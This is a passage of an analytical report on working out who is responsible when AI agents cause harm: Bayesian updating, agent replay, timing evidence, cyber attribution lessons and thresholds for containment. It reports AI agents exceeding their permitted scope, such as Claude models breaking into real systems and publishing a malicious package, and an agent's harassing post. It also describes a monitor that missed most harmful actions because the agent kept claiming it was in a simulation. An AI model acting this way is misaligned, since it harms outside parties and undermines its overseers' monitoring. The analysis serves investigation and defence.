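In the 75% estimate, "autonomous" means only that nobody ordered this particular post, so the operator could still be responsible. The operator may have written a combative SOUL.md and then stopped paying attention, or the agent may have gradually rewritten the file itself. Shambaugh thinks the truth lies somewhere between these. Some lines in the file contain human-looking spelling mistakes, others look machine-written, and the operator couldn't say when "Don't stand down" had appeared. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of agents on a social network, argues that agents configured by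 such files work more like programmable personas than independent actors.

The three figures add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for hijacking. The agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for agents where researchers had found hidden instructions in 2.6% of the content. There is no evidence that such an instruction caused the attack, and an outsider would have needed some reason to plant one about a rejected code change. Giving hijacking a percent or two would still have been safer than giving it zero, because a list of explanations can omit the true one, as Hugging Face's first list did in July.

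### Updating the odds with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a way to work out how much a clue should change such odds. It starts with a prior, the probability of each explanation before considering the clue. It then uses a likelihood, the probability of seeing the clue if that explanation were true:

P(explanation | clue) = P(clue | explanation) × P(explanation) / P(clue),

where P(clue) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the explanations.

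In this example with invented numbers, an investigator assigns prior probabilities of 40% to an autonomous agent, 30% to a directed agent, and 30% to a person impersonating an agent. The investigator then observes round-the-clock activity. An autonomous agent would very probably show this pattern and a directed agent probably would, but a person would need helpers or a scheduling program to produce it.

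| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 40% | 0.9 | 0.360 | about 62% |
| Directed agent | 30% | 0.7 | 0.210 | about 36% |
| Human posing as an agent | 30% | 0.02 | 0.006 | about 1% |

The clue almost rules out a human impostor, but it does very little to show whether the agent acted autonomously or was directed. The odds of autonomy over direction rise only from 1.3:1 to 1.7:1. The probability of autonomy rises from 40% to 62%, but most of that increase comes from redistributing the probability previously assigned to an impostor. Someone who looked only at the 62% could easily mistake the increase for evidence that nobody had given the order.

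To get from there to Shambaugh's ratio of 75 to 20, the remaining clues together would have to be about 2.2 times as likely if the agent was autonomous. That is a modest requirement for the configuration file, the denial and the apology to meet, but most of that evidence depends on believing an anonymous person.

A common mistake is to count one clue several times. Suppose the investigator also notes that the account posted very quickly, and applies the same three likelihoods again. The probability of a human impostor falls from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 3,900. Counting ten versions of the clue would raise the probability of autonomy to about 94%. But constant activity and fast posting both result from software doing the work. The right likelihood for the second clue is its probability given both the explanation and the first clue. Once the investigator knows that software was posting day and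 night, fast posting is almost certain under both agent explanations, so it should barely change the odds between them.

The clues that favour autonomy also overlap. Shambaugh notes that the SOUL.md in the operator's statement matched the one the agent had posted on its blog. But the operator could post to that blog, so one person could have written both copies. The agent commented that its operator had urged restraint only after the attack, but the operator controlled the account that posted the comment. An investigator should treat all this as roughly one piece of testimony and allow that someone may have planted it.

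### Timing and speed as signs of autonomy

To support the possibility of a human impostor, Shambaugh cited an estimate that humans masquerading as bots produced 54% of activity on Moltbook. But the original study, *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), classified accounts rather than activity, and it examined whether people had been prompting the agents, which is much more common than pretending to be one.

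Li relied on the fact that OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule. Moltbook also instructed them to wait at least four hours between visits, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. A person who prompts it at odd moments makes those intervals less regular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give more than 1, although the average gap is the same.

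Li classified 54.8% of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts as human-influenced because they scored above 1. Another 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy, and the rest fell in between. The other 82% of accounts had posted too little for the method to classify. Li had no accounts whose true status was known, so the labels' error rate is unknown.

Li mainly tested the method using a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent had to log in again. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that agents with people behind them returned first, but also explains a rise in regular accounts after the restart by saying that scheduled agents returned before their operators did. These explanations conflict, which weakens the shutdown as a test of the method.

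Irregular timing can also come from software alone. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined 100 of Moltbook's most active agents and found that 99 had irregular timing. The busiest had taken 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, so a person can't have been typing them. This shows that irregular timing is weak evidence of a human directing an agent. It doesn't refute Li's estimate, though, because the study counted comments as well as posts, and agents often comment in response to others.

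Extreme speed is better evidence that software produced the text. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes an agent called eudaemon_0 that posted 6,224 comments in 11 days. Almost half came less than five seconds after the previous one, and some pairs of comments, each more than 500 characters long, arrived milliseconds apart. Speed alone doesn't show who decided what the software should do. Four Moltbook accounts in Li's data wrote 32% of the collected comments, mostly on one day. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds, which suggests both automation and a person directing it. Li concludes that one person was running all four accounts, although the variety of their comments counts against this.

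### Replaying the agent

With a good action log, investigators can rerun the agent's behaviour as well as interpret it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues for follow-up experiments because a harmful act alone doesn't show that a model knowingly worked against its developer. The model may have had a harmless reason for the act.

In the case of Dana's agent, a replay would go like this:

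1. Investigators restore the agent's state just before the deletion. They need the same model version and settings, the same instructions, everything the agent had read, and a copy of the database as it was.
2. They connect the agent's tools to that copy, so that another deletion harms nobody.
3. They let the agent continue many times. Language models choose their output partly at random, so the runs will differ.
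4. They count how many runs end in a deletion.
5. They change one thing, such as removing the tenant's letter, and repeat the whole set.

Suppose the agent deletes the table in 80 of 100 runs with the letter and in none of 100 without it. The letter would be the most likely cause. But no deletions in 100 runs would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so the agent might occasionally delete the table without the letter.

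The rate is one of the likelihoods in Bayes' rule, and it can mislead anyone who ignores the priors. Suppose instead that the agent deletes the table in 2% of replays with no letter and no order, but always deletes it when told to. The deletion is then 50 times as likely with an order as without one. But if only one employee in a thousand in Dana's position would give such an order, an unprompted deletion is still about 20 times as probable as a directed one.

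Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%), it took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. Nine such runs make a single freak result an unlikely explanation, but someone who had run the test only once would probably have seen nothing wrong.

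A low rate in replays doesn't rule an agent out either, because an agent can do something once that it rarely repeats. In one of the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, an internal research model stopped attacking a system after recognising the name of a real company. The original transcript proves that it stopped, but when the researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. Anthropic couldn't tell how long the other runs would have continued. If every further stretch of ten actions had the same 5.5% chance of ending a run, half the runs would have ended within about 120 actions. If a run that continued once was likely to keep continuing, some might never have stopped.

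Replay has several other limits:

- It tests the record investigators have. If Dana sent an order that never reached the log, the restored agent won't receive it, and the deletion may look spontaneous or fail to recur.
- It shows what an agent would do, which doesn't prove that the agent did it. A thief with the database key could have typed a command that the agent was also inclined to give.
- The starting point affects the result. If the replay starts late, the agent's earlier misconduct is already in front of it and may encourage more. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted targets immediately before Mythos 5's next move, the model stopped 90% of the time. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped only 40% of the time.
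- An edit may change more than intended. Removing the letter also shortens what the agent has to read, and a substitute letter may contain clues of its own.
- The stand-in environment may be unconvincing. In Anthropic's longer replays, another Claude model invented the replies from outside systems.

The operator of MJ Rathbun might have been able to attempt a replay, but outsiders couldn't, because they had only the agent's public actions on GitHub. Before anyone came forward, Shambaugh had asked whoever owned the agent for the history of its SOUL.md, because the version the agent had when it wrote the attack may have differed from the one published later. A faithful replay would also need the model in use that night.

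### Finding the responsible agent or step automatically

When several agents share a task, investigators first have to decide which of them to replay, and from which point. The logs may be too long to read, so researchers have tried using language models to do this. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the decisive error in each log, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have let the task succeed. The best automated method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best one for identifying the exact step was right 14.2% of the time.

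Those results are a poor guide to what the best systems can do now, because current models are much better at reading long logs. They show that identifying the agent that made a mistake is easier than finding the mistake itself. The logs came from ordinary failed tasks, in which no agent or outsider was trying to hide anything.

An agent's own account of events can still mislead newer models. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems, built on Claude Opus 4.8, over the transcript in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When the researchers removed this reasoning and left the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. An automated investigator should therefore probably read a transcript both with and without the agent's reasoning, and a person should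 check where the two readings differ.

### Separating the causes in Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic used replay to find out what, besides the open internet connection, had led to its four break-ins. Replay let the researchers change one possible cause at a time.

In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company's chat application and instead attacked a real company with nearly the same name. Its written reasoning acknowledged that the site was real. The researchers replayed the episode with different additions to what the model saw:

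| Addition | Replays in which the model acted against the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A domain record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A banner on the site stating that access was not permitted | 23%, almost all of it only reading |
| A note from the user prohibiting access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real had almost no effect, but making the lack of permission clear had a large effect. This suggests that Opus 4.7 had wrongly assumed it was authorised, which fits its answers to later questions.

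Mythos 5 behaved differently. When the researchers added signs that the internet was real, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it continued with its plan to publish the package in about 45% of replays with or without those signs, so its stated belief that everything was simulated can't have been the main cause of its behavior. The similar break-ins therefore seem to have had different causes in the two models, and a clearer warning about permissions would be a more promising remedy for Opus 4.7 than more evidence that the site was real.

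The exercises also contributed. The internal research model went looking for other systems after its assigned target had shut down automatically. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke its target by giving it a conflicting network address, then tried to quit the exercise, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times before the session ended. When Anthropic replayed the internal model's run with a working way to give up, the model gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

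Anthropic also says one of its own training decisions probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned, although it found no single root cause. It had trained two versions of the model and released the one staff found more usable, which was trained without certain exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The company now calls removing those exercises a mistake.

Anthropic tested how much the choice of model mattered with a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the program running the exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour and the models were right when they suspected a simulation. The comparison between models is more informative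 than the percentages, and it supports blaming Mythos 5 for part of what happened. The newer models' results suggest that replacing it wouldn't have made an open connection safe.

Anthropic did all of this work on its own models. It engaged METR to investigate the same incidents independently, and it published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check that part of the analysis.

### The Kiro dispute

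Nobody outside Amazon has comparable evidence about the December 2025 outage. The company blamed a misconfigured role, while four people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed its coding agent, Kiro. The Decoder reports that the outage lasted 13 hours and that Amazon wrote an internal review of it. Staff also described a second production outage involving another Amazon AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. One senior employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening.

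In a rebuttal that GeekWire called unusually pointed, Amazon said the December event had affected only one of its 39 regions and called the claim of a second event affecting its cloud division entirely false.

Kiro's share of the blame depends on what an engineer would have done with the same task and access. If an engineer would almost never have chosen deletion and Kiro often would, using Kiro raised the risk, and the misconfigured role allowed the deletion to cause an outage.

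Amazon could test this by giving Kiro the original task and role in a copy of the environment, counting the deletions, and then repeating the test with the role corrected. It could also ask engineers who didn't know about the outage how they would have handled the task. Neither Amazon's statement nor the staff accounts mention such a test, so outsiders have only the two parties' conflicting descriptions of records they can't see.

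Amazon said it had since added safeguards, including mandatory review by a colleague before anyone gets access to production systems, which are the ones customers use. This review would help whether the main fault lay with the engineer's settings or with Kiro's choice, so we can't infer from it which explanation Amazon believes. In a later dispute over outages on its shopping site, Amazon again distinguished between an AI tool being involved and being the cause. It said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and that in that incident its systems had let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have.

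## What cyber attribution teaches about evidence

Like outsiders in the Kiro dispute, people who investigate cyberattacks often find that somebody else holds the best records. They have still identified many attackers, and they have made some instructive mistakes. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) rejects the common view that investigators either solve a case or fail. An investigator can be nearly certain about one question while still guessing at another.

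### Technical, operational and strategic questions

Technical investigators ask how the attack happened, including how the intruder got in and what the code did. They can often answer this from files and logs. Operational analysts ask what kind of attack it was and what sort of attacker could have prepared it. They combine the technical findings with political context and other intelligence to develop competing explanations. At the strategic level, leaders and senior analysts ask who was responsible and why, and check the work they receive for weak assumptions.

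Rid and Buchanan expect uncertainty to grow at each level, because the answers depend less on traces and more on judgement. In Dana's case, the host's engineers could quickly confirm that the agent's key had been used to delete the records. A security manager would need longer to decide whether the deletion looked more like a theft or a faulty agent. The company's directors would want to know whether Dana intended it, which they might never learn from the technical evidence.

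Other kinds of evidence help most with the later questions. In 1998, intruders in a campaign called Moonlight Maze took data from the Pentagon, NASA and several universities. Military investigators added intercepted communications and human sources to the computer evidence. They also checked old overhead images of suspect buildings for newly installed communications equipment. The investigators eventually attributed the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

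Rid and Buchanan also warn that analysts may reach the conclusion their superiors expect. Time pressure makes this worse, since political decisions can come before the investigation is finished.

### Solar Sunrise

In February 1998, intruders broke into at least 11 unclassified US military systems. The National Security Archive (2023) uses declassified records to explain why officials suspected Iraq. The United States was sending about 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf during a dispute with Iraq over weapons inspections, and the intruders had entered systems the military needed for logistics and administration. They came in through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. The deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, called the intrusions the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen.

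Investigators traced the route by collecting logs. Harvard, whose systems the intruders had also reached, handed over records on 13 February. The owner of another machine on the route turned off its automatic log trimming and later provided a statement. An FBI record held by the National Security Archive describes a search of two California homes on 25 February, based partly on a court-ordered wiretap of data. Both teenage suspects confessed in front of their parents. An older Israeli teenager, who called himself "The Analyzer", had guided them.

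Nobody had planted the clues pointing to Iraq. The timing was a coincidence, and the intruders' route passed through a provider that people outside Iraq could also use. The intruders didn't need a government's skills. According to The Register (2000), they used a well-known flaw for which a patch had been available for months.

The last computer on an attack's route and the date of the attack are weak evidence of who did it, because an attacker can easily choose both. Before accusing anyone, investigators should ask how many other people could have left the same clues. The Emirates connection made Iraq somewhat more likely, but far more people could exploit a published flaw than worked for Iraqi intelligence, so the initial probability that Iraq was responsible should have been low.

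The same caution would apply if Dana had been told she was being dismissed the day before her agent deleted the records. The timing would justify checking her instructions promptly, but it wouldn't show that she had ordered the deletion, since a tenant's hidden instruction could have reached the agent on any day.

### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It shut down display monitors and Wi-Fi and prevented visitors from printing their tickets. Securelist's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, published by the security company Kaspersky, describes how analysts soon disagreed about the source. One company announced links to Chinese groups. Another noticed similarities to Lazarus, a group widely believed to be North Korean, but declined to attribute the attack. The Washington Post, citing anonymous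 US officials, blamed Russian military spies. Microsoft said it had found a particular exploit in the malware, but retracted the claim a couple of days later.

Kaspersky then found what looked like decisive evidence against Lazarus. Microsoft's programming tools usually add a "Rich header", a hidden list of the tools used to build a program. The header in the malware's file-wiping component exactly matched one in known Lazarus malware. It matched no other file known to Kaspersky, malicious or harmless.

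Some of the researchers remained doubtful because the attack didn't fit Lazarus in other ways. Lazarus protected its hidden code with passwords of more than 30 characters, while this malware used "123". North Korea also had little reason to sabotage a ceremony that Kim Jong-un's sister was attending. The researchers therefore checked the header by hand, as Securelist explains in a second report:

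1. The header listed tools from Visual Studio 6, an old Microsoft programming package.
2. The program referred to a Windows file that did not exist when that package came out.
3. The program's startup code was of a kind that only Visual Studio 2010 produced.
4. A nearly identical program built with the 2010 version had a completely different header.

Somebody had copied the header from Lazarus malware. The researchers also found a second version of the wiper that had a genuine header and no longer waited 60 minutes before shutting computers down. It was apparently built just after the attack on Pyeongchang's hotels. The attackers had probably been in a hurry and forgotten to add the forged header.

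An exact match like this rules out coincidence but does very little to rule out a frame-up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst starts by giving Lazarus a 20% probability, someone framing Lazarus 5%, and everyone else 75%. The match is about equally likely under the first two explanations and very unlikely under the third, so it raises the probability of Lazarus to about 80% and of a framer to about 20%. The odds between them are still 4:1. Only the mismatch inside the file changes those odds, because Lazarus would have had no obvious reason to forge its own header.

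Kaspersky considered a double bluff, in which Lazarus planted a forgery so that investigators would expose it and clear the group. It thought this unlikely because Lazarus couldn't have known whether anyone would be skilled enough to spot the fake.

In October 2020 the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, for the attacks and said its hackers had tried to pass as North Korean and Chinese. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced an indictment accusing two of the officers of developing parts of the malware used in them. An indictment is only an accusation, but the two governments reached the same conclusion.

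The second rule is to check a clue against evidence that a forger would have found harder to change. Rid and Buchanan note that attackers can easily fake their working hours and the language settings in their code. By contrast, the makers of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, needed detailed knowledge of the plant and probably had to test the code on the same type of centrifuge, which very few organisations could do.

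An AI agent's name, writing style and configuration files are all easy to forge. Language models may also make consistent forgeries easier, because an attacker can ask one to rewrite a whole program in another group's style. Comparing one part of a file with another may therefore expose fewer fakes in future. Records that a different organisation holds should keep more of their value as evidence.

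### Tracking an attacker without a name

Security companies often track an attacker for months before deciding who it is. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, uses three stages:

- **Activity cluster.** Analysts group related events, usually at least two, and write down why they belong together. A phishing email at one bank and an infection at another might contain the same malicious file. The cluster gets a label such as CL-STA-0001, where "STA" means a suspected state motive. Other codes cover criminal, mixed and unknown motives.
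- **Temporary group.** Analysts promote a cluster when they are confident that a single actor is behind it. They normally watch for at least six months first, so that they don't combine unrelated events.
- **Named actor.** This requires strong evidence from several reliable sources about the attacker, its methods, its infrastructure and its victims.

A temporary label lets defenders use the evidence while analysts are still working out who the attacker is. Collier and Ronis (2023), in *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution*, cite the 2020 SolarWinds compromise, in which attackers reached their victims through a software supplier. The security firm Mandiant soon published details of the attackers under the label UNC2452 ("UNC" stands for "uncategorized"). Many months later, it merged that label with APT29, a known Russian group. Mandiant now belongs to Google, and Google Threat Intelligence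 Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) renames APT29 "ICE RELIC" but keeps UNC labels for early investigations.

Analysts can also record a possible link without merging two labels. Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution* calls a link "suspected" at high or moderate confidence and a "possible association" at low confidence. Keeping the labels separate matters because a mistaken merger is hard to undo once other people rely on it. Analysts first attributed intrusions using the Winnti malware to one group, then discovered that several groups used it. Collier and Ronis say the name lost much of its meaning as companies applied it inconsistently.

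Rid and Buchanan write that almost any legal, diplomatic or military response requires identifying the offender first, but Collier and Ronis say that a small organisation may never need more than a set of related technical clues. These claims concern different actions. A company can block a malicious file without accusing anyone, while retaliation requires a target and must meet legal conditions.

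Publishing the clues can stop an attack. Kaspersky exposed the Miniduke and Icefog campaigns in 2013 without naming a suspect or a country, and both disappeared. But when another campaign, NetTraveler, was exposed, its operators moved their servers to Hong Kong and carried on.

The same method could work for the agent that was sending rent demands to tenants. Suppose tenants of two companies receive demands that name the same bank account. Analysts could open a cluster, mark its owner as unknown and share the account number so that banks could block payments that day. If a third company's tenants receive demands naming a different account, analysts could open a second cluster and record a possible association with the first. They could merge the clusters if a model provider found both sets of conversations under one customer, but should keep them separate if the provider found two unrelated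 customers using the same template.

Unit 42's labels would need changes for agents. They include a motive, but people investigating agents also need a separate entry for whether the agent acted on its own, followed orders, was hijacked or took no part. That entry can remain "unknown" while the label is in use. The label shouldn't include the name of a model or software, because readers may take it for the culprit, as they did with CyberGym. Six months is also far too long to watch an agent that may run for only a day. Unit 42 allows faster promotion when a major incident produces an unusual amount of good data, and a provider's logs could supply such data.

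### Stating how sure one is

Intelligence agencies use set phrases for probabilities, so that "likely" means roughly the same thing to everyone. These are the scales in the US intelligence community's analytic standards and in Britain's "probability yardstick", as it stood when Britain blamed the GRU in 2020:

| US phrase | Range | UK phrase | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
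| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

Shambaugh's 75% estimate that MJ Rathbun acted autonomously would count as "likely" on both scales. The 20% chance that its operator ordered the attack would count as "highly unlikely" on the British scale. Someone deciding whether to give that operator another agent might still consider 20% too high, so it helps to give the number as well as the phrase.

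Agencies rate their confidence separately from probability, as high, moderate or low, according to the quality of the evidence and reasoning. Two investigators could both put the chance that an autonomous agent was responsible at 60%, one after 100 replays and the other after reading one blog post. The first should have more confidence in the estimate. Under US standards, analysts should not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. The British statement on the GRU did combine them, but gave both explicitly, expressing "high confidence" that the unit was "almost certainly (95%+)" responsible. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* found that only some governments' public accusations mention evidence or probability.

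Confidence can also depend on how specific the claim is. Collier and Ronis describe analysts who are highly confident that an attacker works for Russia but less sure which Russian group it is.

To rate individual pieces of evidence, Unit 42 adapts the Admiralty System. Analysts rate the source from A (reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if its reliability is unknown. They rate the information from 1 (confirmed by independent sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if they have no basis to judge it. Unit 42 gives its own monitoring data an A by default and lowers the rating if someone may have interfered with the logging. An internet address starts at 4, because many services can share one address and its users can change quickly. Analysts can improve the score if, for example, the address is written into the malware and the malware is contacting it.

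Here is how an investigator might score some of the evidence in Dana's case:

| Evidence | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The host's record of the deletion | A1 | The agent's separate log shows the same command |
| The internet address that sent the command | A4 | The host recorded it reliably, but many customers may share it |
| The tenant's letter, found only in the agent's log | B2 | It fits the other evidence, but nobody has confirmed it |
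| Dana's denial | F3 | It is plausible, but she has a reason to lie |

In a case study, Unit 42 describes entering scored evidence in a table that helps calculate an overall level of confidence. A review board also examines the findings before analysts promote a cluster of activity. This process makes it easier for a colleague to challenge a particular score. But adding up scores can count the same evidence twice, as can applying Bayes' rule. Rid and Buchanan are sceptical of attempts to calculate attribution and warn that formal models can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. The scores are probably most useful as a record of why investigators trusted each clue, and the final probability should remain a judgement.

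### Where agents differ from human attackers

Cyber analysts identify attacker groups largely by their habits, such as the tools they reuse and the order in which they work. Even human attackers share many of these habits. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (2025) found that 64% of the groups it examined had no behaviour that set them apart, even after it added information from more reports.

AI agents probably make attribution harder. Many operators use the same model, so unrelated operators' agents may write similar code and try similar commands. An operator who switches models, as MJ Rathbun's did, may look like several attackers. In late November, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) reported that attackers' autonomous agents used standard tools but left distinct operational traces. Such traces could help investigators recognise an agent's work, but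 if they come from the model or the agent software, they will also appear when another customer uses it.

Motive is also a weaker guide to identifying AI agents than human attackers. Kaspersky's doubts about Lazarus rested partly on what North Korea would have wanted. Spies tend to pursue similar targets for years, but an agent's aims may last only as long as its task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do well on a test and had no lasting quarrel with the company, so investigators would not have found them by listing its enemies.

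The skill an attack required also narrows the list of suspects less than it used to, because an operator can rent a capable model to carry out an attack they couldn't carry out themselves. Unusual access remains informative. If an agent had the layout of a private database before it connected, investigators should ask who could have supplied it.

Agents can leave much better evidence than human intruders do. A provider's logs may contain the instruction, the hijacker's text and the agent's plan, whereas a human attacker's orders may exist only in a conversation. Investigators can also replay an agent, which they can't do with a person. Rid and Buchanan thought that only states could attribute the most sophisticated attacks with high certainty, because states had the widest range of intelligence. With hosted agents, private companies may hold the decisive records, and in July two of them found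 the source by comparing their records.

Investigators lose most of these advantages when an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private machine. Until they find that machine, they have to work from the victims' records, which contain fewer traces of personal habits than a human intruder might have left.

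## How sure one must be before containing an agent

If records keep disappearing during the investigation, the host in Dana's case has to decide whether to stop the agent before anyone knows the cause. The host could mistakenly leave a responsible agent running or stop one that had nothing to do with the deletions. If the first mistake would do far more harm than the second, the host should stop the agent even if it is probably not the source.

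### A threshold for containment

A simple decision rule needs six estimates:

- *p* is the probability that this agent is the source, which investigators estimate from logs, replays and other clues.
- *h* is the harm per hour while the source keeps running.
- *e* is the share of that harm that containment would stop if this agent is the source.
- *T* is the expected number of hours until attribution.
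- *c* is the hourly cost of containment, such as repair requests that nobody passes on.
- *F* is its fixed cost, such as the work of shutting the agent down and restarting it.

Assume that a responsible agent would otherwise run until attribution. Containing it then prevents harm worth e × h × T if it is the source, and nothing if it isn't, so the expected benefit is p × e × h × T. The cost is F + cT in both cases. Containment is worthwhile when

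p > (F + cT) / (e × h × T).

In this invented example, the harm costs $50,000 an hour. Containment would stop only 80% of it, because some commands the agent has already sent would still run. Containment costs $4,000 an hour plus a fixed $20,000.

| Time until attribution | Cost of containment | Harm prevented if this agent is the source | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $24,000 | $40,000 | 60% |
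| 2 hours | $28,000 | $80,000 | 35% |
| 6 hours | $44,000 | $240,000 | 18% |
| 24 hours | $116,000 | $960,000 | 12% |
| 1 week | $692,000 | $6,720,000 | 10% |

Slow attribution is therefore a reason to contain the agent sooner, although people may be tempted to wait because they know so little. When attribution takes longer, containment prevents more hours of harm for the same fixed cost, which lowers the threshold. The threshold never falls below c / (e × h), which is 10% here. Without a fixed cost, it would be 10% however long attribution took.

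The rule sets the threshold slightly too high if an agent found responsible for the harm would have to be shut down anyway. Containing it early then only brings the fixed cost forward, which lowers the two-hour threshold from 35% to 28%.

Damage already done doesn't count towards *h*. At PocketOS the deletion was over, so the case for stopping the agent depended on what it might do next.

People who order a stop can also underestimate how much disruption it will cause. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of legal powers to halt dangerous systems, describes a US government order of 12 June 2026 requiring Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The disruption can also outlast the stop. After the US government halted deepwater drilling in response to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon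 blowout, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

### Harm that grows or can't be undone

The thresholds in the table are for harm that is the same every hour. If the harm is $50,000 in the first hour and doubles each hour, the two-hour threshold falls from 35% to 23%, and the six-hour threshold falls from 18% to under 2%.

When harm is growing, relying on the average time until attribution can also lead the host to underestimate the harm. An investigation that is equally likely to take one hour or eleven takes six hours on average. Six hours of doubling harm would cost about $3 million, but the average cost of the two possibilities is about $51 million, nearly all of it from the eleven-hour case. The host would need to consider how long the investigation might take if it went badly.

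Irreversible harm lowers the threshold in a similar way. If the host can restore deleted records from a backup, *h* includes only the cost of restoring them and the loss of whatever the backup missed. Suppose that the agent, if it is responsible for the deletions, has a 10% chance of destroying the backup within two hours, which would cost the host $2 million. Containment would prevent 80% of that expected loss, or $160,000, and the two-hour threshold would fall to about 12%.

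Containment can also do irreversible harm, for example if a tenant left without heating becomes seriously ill. That risk adds to the expected harm of containment. If it is large enough, the host shouldn't stop the whole agent, however high *p* is, and needs a narrower measure.

### Several explanations and several measures

In practice the host has several measures and four explanations to consider, rather than the one measure and one suspect discussed so far. Each measure would prevent more harm under some explanations than under others. For each measure, the host can multiply the harm the measure would prevent under each explanation by that explanation's probability, add up the results, and subtract the harm the measure itself would cause.

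Some measures are worthwhile under every explanation, so the host should take them first, without needing to know the probabilities. The next table gives invented estimates of how much of the harm each measure would stop. Without any measure, the harm over a day would be $1.2 million.

| Measure | Agent acted alone | Dana ordered it | Outsider hijacked the agent | Thief used the key | Cost for a day |
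|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the key's right to delete | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | $5,000 |
| Stop the agent | 80% | 50% | 80% | 0% | $116,000 |
| Suspend Dana's login | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% | $10,000 |

Withdrawing the right to delete would prevent more than $1 million of harm whoever was responsible, so the host should do it at once. That would leave only $120,000 of harm for the other two measures to prevent. Even if the agent were certainly the source, stopping it would then save at most $96,000, which is less than stopping it costs. Suspending Dana's login would have been worthwhile if there was more than about a 1% chance that she had ordered the deletions, but once the right to delete is withdrawn, that threshold rises to 14%. A cheap measure that works whoever is responsible therefore also protects suspected people and agents, because it makes acting against them harder to justify.

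Hugging Face acted on a similar principle in July, before it knew who the intruder was. Aviation regulators have done the same. Perez recounts that the US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, days after the model's second fatal crash and before any finding of cause. China had grounded it two days earlier. The US regulator let the aircraft fly again once it had specified the repairs each one needed. This didn't depend on investigators finishing their work.

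After taking the first measure, the host can ask what further evidence might change its next decision. Dana's messages to the agent might change it, because they could move her above or below 14%. Finding out whether the agent misread its task or followed a tenant's hidden instruction wouldn't change anything that night, though it would matter before the agent restarted. Evidence of a thief would be urgent if the key also let its holder copy tenants' bank details, since withdrawing the right to delete wouldn't prevent copying.

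### When more evidence is worth the wait

Doctors face a similar choice when they can treat a patient, run a test first, or do neither. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that the patient has the disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold and treat without testing above the higher one. A test is worthwhile only between the two, where its result could change the decision.

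The same reasoning works for an agent. In this example, the host has no narrower measure than stopping the agent, puts the probability that it is the source at 30%, and expects attribution to take a day. It could spend an hour comparing its own records with the agent's log. If the agent is responsible, this check has an 80% chance of showing it. If the agent isn't responsible, the check always comes back clean. These are the expected costs over the day, including any harm that continues:

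| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never contain | $360,000 |
| Contain for the whole day | $188,000 |
| Contain now, check, and release the agent if the result is clean | $173,000 |
| Check first, and contain only if the result implicates the agent | $166,000 |

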